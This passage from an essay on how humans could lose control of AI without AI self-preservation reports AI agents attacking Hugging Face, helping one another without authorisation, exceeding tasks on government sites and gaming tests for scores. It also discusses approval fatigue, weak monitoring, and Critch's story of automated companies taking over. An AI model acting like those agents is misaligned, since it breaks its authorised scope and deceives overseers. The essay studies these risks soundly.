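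That is an odd motive for an attack on another company, but it fits the evidence on reward hacking better than the evidence on survival. Redwood Research has likewise reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, seem to game tests because it raises their scores. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* notes that the agents at Hugging Face also took unauthorised actions to help one another. An agent can care about scoring or be ready to help other agents without wanting to stay in operation.

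According to OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Agents that would have accepted shutdown could have done the same damage in that time, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. OpenAI's loss of control was temporary. After the discovery, it moved to contain the agents, and it later paused some of its training.

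Some incidents can be explained without a motive. In 2025, a coding agent wiped a company's production database. Deleting the data didn't help the agent stay in operation, and it is hard to see what task it could have served, so error is the simplest explanation. An agent with no interest in survival could make the same mistake, and so could one that fully shared its users' goals.

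## How handing decisions to AI systems weakens human control

An organisation can lose control of its decisions even if its AI system never resists anyone. This can happen gradually, as managers hand over more work and the checks on that work stop having any effect. Suppose a benefits office with 20 caseworkers decides 2,000 applications for housing support a day. It introduces an AI system that applies the office's rules, makes occasional mistakes and has no preference about whether it keeps running.

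### From advice to approval

At first, the system only makes recommendations. A caseworker reads the application and the system's recommendation, then decides. The caseworker is formally in charge, and mostly in practice too, but the recommendation already has some influence. People tend to accept automated recommendations even when other information contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias.

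*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave them a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the least experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

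Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one in only about 7% of cases, and the AI improved their performance overall. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Automation bias appeared in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. In both studies, people made their own assessment before they saw the AI's. This may partly explain the smaller effects, but an office that wants to save time will usually show its staff the recommendation first.

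The benefits office then has the system draft each decision for a caseworker to approve or reject. The caseworker still formally makes every decision, but in practice only decides whether to object, which takes more work than approving because it means reopening the file and writing new reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the errors when a correction took extra effort. Having the system explain its recommendations may not help much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

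### When approval becomes routine

After some months of mostly good drafts from an AI system, the caseworkers approve almost everything. Their office still records a name beside each decision, but the name is no longer evidence that anyone read the file.

The best data on routine approval come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before acting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they stop to think about a proposal.

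Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Real users might do better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a product change that replaces most human approvals with an automated check. Still, the decline is what one would expect if people get tired of approving requests.

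Other companies report the same problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity and Anthropic called approval fatigue a core vulnerability in their responses to a United States government consultation. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down.

People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still monitor the agent, and that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

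The rate at which users interrupt Claude doesn't show that oversight works. Users often interrupted to supply missing technical information or because Claude was slow, so we can't tell how many harmful actions they stopped. People were also less involved in harder work on Anthropic's public API, taking part in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The consequences are limited for now, since Claude classified only 0.8% of all actions as apparently irreversible.

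### More decisions than people can check

Twenty caseworkers who each check 80 decisions a day cover 1,600 of the system's 2,000 daily decisions, or 80%. Because the system has lowered the cost of each decision, the office starts to reassess each existing claim whenever the claimant's income or rent changes. The total rises to 100,000 decisions a day, and the same 20 people now cover 1.6%. The office would need 1,000 caseworkers to get back to 80%.

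People still formally supervise the system, but they review only a 1.6% sample of its decisions, so the system makes more than 98% of them alone. Reviewers also miss some errors in the files they check, so they find at most 1.6% of all errors.

Something similar happened to code review at a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that normally take effect only after colleagues review them. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company roughly reached that goal after ten months.

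Over that time, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half. People still reviewed more pull requests than before, but on these figures, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

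He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, and AI-written changes were no less likely than others to receive a human review. But these measures miss hidden defects and problems that take a long time to appear, so the company can't be sure that checking less did no harm. The evidence also comes from a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

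*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub and found that people kept reviewing about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For developers who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. But these developers' rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the gap comes from differences between developers that predate the agents. Some firms have deliberately given up human review. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

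The benefits office can make better use of its 20 caseworkers in several ways. Suppose that 1% of its 100,000 daily decisions (1,000) are wrong, and that caseworkers recognise every error they see unless otherwise stated in the table. All the numbers are invented except the 89%, which comes from Anthropic's test of its automated check.

| Method of review | Share of decisions people check | Errors caught per day |
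|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.6% | 16 |
| Random sample, twice as fast and equally careful | 3.2% | 32 |
| Random sample, twice as fast but missing half the errors | 3.2% | 16 |
| The riskiest cases, if these contain half of all errors | 1.6% | 500 |
| AI reviewer that catches 89% of errors | 0% | 890 |
| AI reviewer that catches 89% of half the errors and none of the rest | 0% | 445 |

Faster review barely helps. To check all 100,000 decisions, each caseworker would have less than six seconds per file.

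Choosing cases by risk helps much more, but the office then depends on its method for estimating risk. The other 500 errors are in cases that looked safe, and caseworkers who see only risky cases will never learn about them. The office could set aside some of its capacity for random checks. Checking a random sample of 200 apparently safe cases a day would turn up about one of those errors, too few to help most of the people affected but enough to show that the method misses some errors.

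People who check a small random sample of an AI system's decisions can stay in control of its overall performance, even though they no longer control individual decisions. Factories have long checked their products this way. But sampling works badly for rare disasters. If the system makes one catastrophic decision a day, reviewers who check a random 1.6% of its decisions will take about two months on average to find one.

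### What AI reviewers change

In Anthropic's test, the automated AI check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 143. The testers blocked only six commands that the AI check would have let through, so using both would have raised the total to 943. A manager who saw those numbers could sensibly decide that human approval wasn't worth the effort.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that an automated check is better than asking people for constant approvals, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection against malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

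With an AI reviewer, the office depends on a second system that somebody has to check. The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the system it reviews, especially if both use the same model. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of AI answers to surgical patients' questions, warns of such correlated errors and notes that AI judges can favour their own outputs. The last row of the table shows how a reviewer with correlated errors could report 445 errors a day and appear to be working well while missing 555 others.

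The caseworkers could still discover this by sampling decisions that the reviewer had passed. A daily sample of 1,600 would contain about two errors if the reviewer caught 89% of all errors, and about nine if it had the blind spot. But they might not have time for sampling if the better reviewer also wrongly flagged 1% of the correct decisions and sent everything it flagged to a person. They would then receive about 1,880 flagged cases a day, which is more than they can check. Sampling would also help only if they can recognise a wrong decision.

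### Losing the skill to judge

Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. If this happens in a benefits office, the caseworkers still have the authority to overrule any decision, but they no longer know which ones they should overrule.

Two studies of colonoscopy reached different results. In one, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at examinations that doctors carried out without AI. Doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

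Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before that period and 27.2% after it, not a significant difference. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but once they stopped using it, their results were not significantly different from before. Thirteen doctors are too few to rule out a small loss of skill. The doctors also kept practising throughout, because they still examined patients themselves while the AI looked for polyps.

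People may lose more of their own ability when AI does the thinking for them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but once they had to work without it, they did worse and were more likely to give up. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse after the researchers took it away, although weaker solvers may have asked more often. These experiments show only short-term effects, so we can't infer from them what happens over years in a job.

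*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that whether people keep their skills depends on how they use AI, not on whether they have it, which would fit the evidence so far. But the benefits office uses AI in about the worst way for keeping skills, since its caseworkers spend their days approving finished AI drafts. Experienced caseworkers may remember how to decide a difficult case, but new recruits will never have decided one.

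### Handing over personal decisions

People also delegate decisions when no employer tells them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. It describes such conversations as having disempowerment potential.

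Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest and apparently sent its answers word for word. A few later said that they regretted it and that the message hadn't sounded like them.

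Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more positively than average, except when the conversation showed that they had acted against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret. This matters for control because companies often rely on complaints and ratings to find problems, and people who are happy to hand over a decision won't complain. Among conversations that users rated, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the kind of people who give ratings may have changed.

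These users haven't lost control over AI, because they can still close the chat and write their own messages. Sharma and colleagues also point out that deskilling isn't always disempowering. Most people today can't navigate by the stars, but they can get where they want to go with satellite navigation.

### Removing self-preservation

Self-preservation played no part in the benefits office example, because the system was indifferent to its own shutdown. Caseworkers approved bad drafts because they were tired and checking took effort. They checked a smaller share of decisions because the number of decisions grew faster than the number of staff, and they lost skills they no longer practised. A fixed formula with no goals could have had the same effects if people had trusted it as much.

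Now suppose the government changes what counts as income, and the system keeps applying the old rule to some self-employed applicants. It would apply the new rule if anyone pointed out the mistake, and it would stop if anyone switched it off. But the affected files look normal, the AI reviewer makes the same mistake, and the caseworkers no longer know the rules well enough to notice, so nobody intervenes. This is passive loss of control on the scale of one office.

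A system that wanted to keep running could make the situation worse by confining its mistakes to files that nobody checks, or by writing drafts that tired reviewers would find easy to approve. Training a system to produce work that people approve may also lead to such drafts, even if the system has no survival motive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users tire. A system that hid its mistakes to protect itself would add a great deal of risk in an office where people would otherwise catch most of them, but little where people have stopped checking.

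### Whether people can take the decisions back

One could object that the office chose to delegate and can change its mind. People trust accountants with their taxes and pilots with their lives, and no one says they have lost control. On this view, delegation is a way to use control, and it counts as a loss of control only if something prevents people from revoking it.

The objection is right about many cases. If the benefits office can give up the reassessments and go back to 2,000 applications a day, with staff who still know how to decide them, it has been careless but it hasn't lost control. But the right to revoke a delegation is of little use if people can't tell that they should use it, or if the office has no other way to do the work. If the office has only 20 caseworkers and they have forgotten the rules, switching the system off would leave people without the money they need for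 rent. An organization that takes decisions back can fall behind its rivals, and long dependence may eventually make taking them back impossible.

The applicants also had no say in the managers' decision to delegate to AI systems. Even the managers approved only a series of small changes that each seemed reasonable at the time, and never chose the final arrangement as a whole.

Delegating to an AI system can be better than not delegating when people can check its work. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used an AI model to help assess patients. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up claims, in 6.5% of its responses. They spotted most of the hallucinations, and doctors and AI together made fewer errors overall. These doctors had the expertise to judge the AI's responses and could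 question it when something looked wrong.

Human review can exist on paper without catching errors, so an organisation has to test it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The benefits office could add 20 wrong decisions a day to the files that its caseworkers review. If they catch 18, the office has some reason to trust their approval, but if they catch only two, its supervision has failed, and it may still have time to retrain them. The paper also recommends regular practice without AI and using reviewers who gain nothing from approving the output. These measures take time away from processing claims, so managers who need to cut costs will be tempted to drop them first.

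## How competition between firms and states removes the option to stop

A public benefits office has no rivals, so managers who want to restore checks mainly have to find the money and the skilled staff. A company that restores them may also lose customers to a competitor that hasn't. Competitive pressure is the disadvantage a firm or state faces if it keeps safeguards its rivals have dropped. People can have a working off switch and full authority to use it, but leave the system running because any of them who stopped would fall too far behind their rivals.

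### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms sell services run by AI agents, and each decides whether a person must sign off on the agents' important decisions. Sign-off catches some errors but slows the work. If both firms keep it, each earns 3. If only one drops it, that firm earns 4 by taking customers from the other, which earns 1. If both drop it, neither has an advantage and each earns 2. The table gives one firm's earnings.

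| | Rival keeps sign-off | Rival drops sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps sign-off | 3 | 1 |
| Firm drops sign-off | 4 | 2 |
| Firm drops sign-off and pays a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

A firm earns one point more by dropping sign-off, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 2 points each, although they would each earn 3 if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Either firm could bring sign-off back on its own, but its earnings would fall from 2 to 1.

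A penalty of 2 for dropping sign-off reverses the result. A firm that keeps sign-off now earns 3 instead of 2 if the other firm keeps it too, and 1 instead of 0 if the other drops it. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. Neither firm would incur the penalty, because both would keep sign-off. Firms therefore have a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind them all. States are worse off because no authority above them can impose the penalty.

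No AI system in this game wants anything, so removing self-preservation doesn't change any number in the table. But the game also leaves out many things that could make firms more careful.

The example so far leaves out accidents. Suppose dropping sign-off brings a 20% chance of an accident that costs 10, for an expected cost of 2. If the firm pays for all the damage, this risk has the same effect as the penalty. If customers and the public bear three quarters of the cost, the firm expects to pay only 0.5 and still drops sign-off. Damage to its reputation would raise the firm's share of the cost if customers find out about the accident and can go elsewhere.

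Firms also compete repeatedly, so each could keep sign-off for as long as the other does and drop it for good after a breach. A firm that drops sign-off first gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the later losses add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than the gain whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. So patient firms can restrain each other without a regulator if each can see what the other is doing and both expect the competition to continue. The later losses don't deter a firm that expects its next system to win the whole market, because it expects the competition to end there.

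The result also depends on who would suffer from a disaster. In the baseline model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a race with many rounds of development, safe developers spend more and progress more slowly, but only the unsafe ones bear the risk they create. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a disaster that would hit everyone, and finds that players race no matter how large the disaster would be. If a rival would race anyway, a player who holds back faces much the same risk of disaster and also gives up the prize.

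*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this picture for states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It argues that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If these papers are right, the 4 in the table is too high, and a state that understood its position would hold back without penalty. The danger would then come from states that misjudge their position, which is a more hopeful problem because evidence and argument might solve it.

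### When caution costs the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

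A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the calculation is short. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$. But each of the $n$ teams would win $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases the team has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

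$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with $\mu$, because capability then matters more to the outcome and skimping on precautions gives a team less of an advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know only their own capability and when they know every team's. The table applies their formulas with $\mu = 1$.

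| Teams and enmity | Risk of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams that don't know how capable they are removes the risk entirely, but much of the risk returns once they find out. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity $e$, up to a maximum of 1. It can be careful without losing the race only if it is well ahead.

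The AI systems in this model have no motives. The model assumes that fewer precautions make a disaster more likely, whether or not the disaster involves a system that protects itself. A small extension shows what might happen if developers removed self-preservation. Suppose that skipping all precautions makes disaster certain when systems protect themselves, but causes it only half the time when they don't. The two ignorant teams with enmity 1 choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% risk. Removing self-preservation would lower that risk to 25% if the teams kept the same precautions.

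But the teams wouldn't keep their precautions, because each one now prevents only half as much harm as before, while winning is worth at least as much. Both teams would skip precautions altogether, and the risk of disaster would go back up to 50%. A bigger improvement would still help. If skipping every precaution caused a disaster only 10% of the time, the risk could not exceed 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how competition can cancel out the benefit of a safer design.

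The original model is also very simple. It has a single winner, a single disaster and no chance to recover, and it assumes that teams calculate correctly, so its percentages are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more useful, but even that varies. If capability matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

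### Companies that no one directs

In the race model, people keep control until a disaster happens. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a slower loss of control in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, technology firms sell software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind.

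The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another because they can close deals faster that way. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can mine, build and repair what it needs without outside input. Within a few years, most of their employees have retired on generous terms. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed.

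Each company is roughly maximising production, but its actual objective is encoded in a large network of parameters that nobody understands. Board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people or only keep them satisfied. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The story ends with the companies using up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

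Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software automates engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand regular reports, but some countries attract business with looser rules and the others either follow or lose influence. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, correcting or shutting down one company would achieve little, because others would take over its business.

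The story includes some self-defence, since the facilities are "well-defended". Without those defences, people could walk in and switch the machines off, but they would then lose the food and power the machines supply. In the version with automated banks, governments would also have to fight the people who depend on the companies. Self-preservation makes the production web harder to stop, but people had lost the ability to direct it long before anyone tried to stop it.

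The drift in the companies' objectives is a weaker part of the story. A fully automated company could trade as fast as any other and still spend its profits as its shareholders want. Competition would force it to be efficient, but wouldn't by itself turn it against its owners. The story therefore requires a conflict between the companies' goals and what people want, and people must be unable to detect it. Competition contributes by putting companies that slow down to check at a disadvantage. Even companies that served their shareholders perfectly might harm everyone else, as polluting firms do now. Critch thinks people should work on both problems, by giving the systems better preferences and by reducing the pressure to produce.

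### Systems that last because they are hard to replace

Competition also affects which AI systems remain in use. Suppose firms run 100 systems, half of them easy to replace and half hard. Every year they replace 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the replacements are again half easy and half hard. The number of hard-to-replace systems rises to 60 after one year, 67 after two, and eventually about 83, even though no system has tried to survive and no firm has set out to make itself dependent.

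*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) builds a much larger argument on this mechanism. Evolution by natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and traits that affect how widely each variant spreads. AI systems meet all three conditions, since firms run many different models, base new ones on old ones and copy what sells. In his example, one AI is simple to deactivate and another is tightly integrated into daily operations. People are much more likely to deactivate the first, so the second spreads.

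Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system at people's expense, whether or not the system intends to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) even applies the term to an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. He also expects selection to favour AIs with loose constraints. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will usually earn more for its owner.

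Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves. These systems perform far better, but nobody fully understands them.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply by comparing AI systems to domestic animals, as Boudry also does when arguing against the idea of a machine survival instinct. Dogs meet Hendrycks's three conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated as long as people control which models get copied. They grant that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and may build AI weapons.

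They also argue that competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competing suppliers would cut corners.

These are good counterexamples to any claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous. But in both industries careless firms lose customers and face lawsuits and strict regulation, so both industries belong in the bottom row of the two-firm table. Boudry and Friederich accept that their argument depends on such penalties, and that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well.

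Evolution and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding of AI can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex system only by how it behaves in tests, which may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that usefulness and controllability conflict. They have argued elsewhere that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect who is in charge, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence.

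Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess computers have become much stronger over decades without becoming harder to control. He adds that developers retrain a model when it behaves deceptively, so deception is a disadvantage in the market. This is true of deception that developers notice, but when they miss it, they select for models that deceive well.

Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral, would be dangerous. Selection would then favour copies that survive people's attempts to delete them, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Self-preserving behaviour would then result from competition, and might return in the copies even after developers had removed it from the original systems. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software,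 with no permanent winner. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators still have no measure of when supervised breeding has become open evolution.

The domestication argument is persuasive about motives. Developers who want obedient systems have a reasonable chance of getting them, at least while they control the copying. But domesticating something doesn't guarantee that the breeder can stop using it. Wheat is domesticated and has no preferences, yet people couldn't give it up next year without a famine. Even if all 83 systems in the example were fully obedient, the firms that run them would struggle to do without them.

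### Pressure and restraint in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team in the race model follows a similar rule, since it can be cautious only when it is well ahead. The policy change is the year's clearest case of pressure overriding caution, and it came from a company that had made caution part of its identity. Anthropic would have faced the same competitive pressure even if every model were indifferent to shutdown.

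OpenAI's behaviour suggests that competition does not always prevent a firm from pausing. In August, after learning that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. No law required these steps, and no rival had promised to do the same. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), tighter security caused significant costs and delays, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

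OpenAI stopped training again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. Inc. Russia reports that the company promised to resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards, and warned that it might have to pause again. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models' internet access blocked. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

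Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release is stronger evidence of restraint than a short pause in training, since customers can go to a rival in the meantime.

These decisions show that competition doesn't make stopping impossible, but not how much competitive pressure a firm can withstand. OpenAI stopped after accidents that embarrassed it and forced it to notify more than 100 organisations, so OpenAI itself would have suffered much of the harm from carrying on. A model that ignores its limits may also be a bad product. The training pauses lasted weeks at most, and nobody has yet seen a leading firm stay stopped for a year while its rivals overtook it.

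The heads of the companies seem to see the problem much as the two-firm game describes it. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, but slowing down required the others to agree. A firm that dislikes the race but can't quit unilaterally would ask for a collective slowdown while continuing to build, even though this may look hypocritical.

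Governments have so far been reluctant to impose the penalty. Inc. Russia reports that President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI threats, but said the United States would not slow down because it had a substantial lead over China. Under the race model, a large lead should make it safer to slow down, but Trump apparently thinks caution would use up the lead.

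On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, claimed that the accord had a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Her question is fair, even though she runs a firm that sells AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

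The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories to set dates. According to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed that by the end of December it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that models don't access digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

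Audits could help firms restrain one another, because a firm is more likely to keep a burdensome safeguard if it can see that its rivals are keeping theirs. The audits would need to reveal safeguards without revealing capabilities, because in the race model teams are less careful when they know one another's capabilities. But none of the White House's listed commitments limits the pace of development or obliges a company to stop, and a signatory that breaks a voluntary promise risks only its reputation. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making the accord binding. That would change the firms' incentives if the penalty for breaking it outweighed the gain.

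## Whether a loss of control that no AI defends can be permanent

The caseworkers in the benefits office and the managers in Critch's story lost control without any AI system resisting them, so it seems they could regain it. If no system resists, people can switch the systems off, retrain staff and rewrite the rules once they see the harm. The harm may last a decade, but the loss of control would be neither permanent nor catastrophic. If this objection is right, people lose control permanently only when an AI system defends its position.

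The objection has some historical support. Countries gave up leaded petrol and the gases that were damaging the ozone layer, although whole industries depended on both.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever getting it back. They could still be numerous and prosperous, and hold every formal office. The paper describes human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low value only describes one moment, so a reply has to explain why the value would stay low when no AI system is trying to keep it there.

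### What institutions need people for

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed reply in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, and ask why. Chin and colleagues mention sceptics who think humanity can't lose control because it never had any. In its article *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours grants that these institutions also produce wars and pollution, but points out that people have on the whole become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them.

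People control institutions openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions have also needed people to do their work, which gave them a reason to keep people healthy, skilled and reasonably willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reason disappears as AI takes over the work, and that voting and buying may be too weak on their own.

Most people influence what firms produce by spending what they earn from work. For example, households might buy 70 of the 100 units an economy produces, while firms and governments buy the rest. If AI then raises output to 1,000 units and households can afford 140, they are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%, so producers mostly serve other customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer get what they need to live, for instance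 because automated firms outbid them for land and energy.

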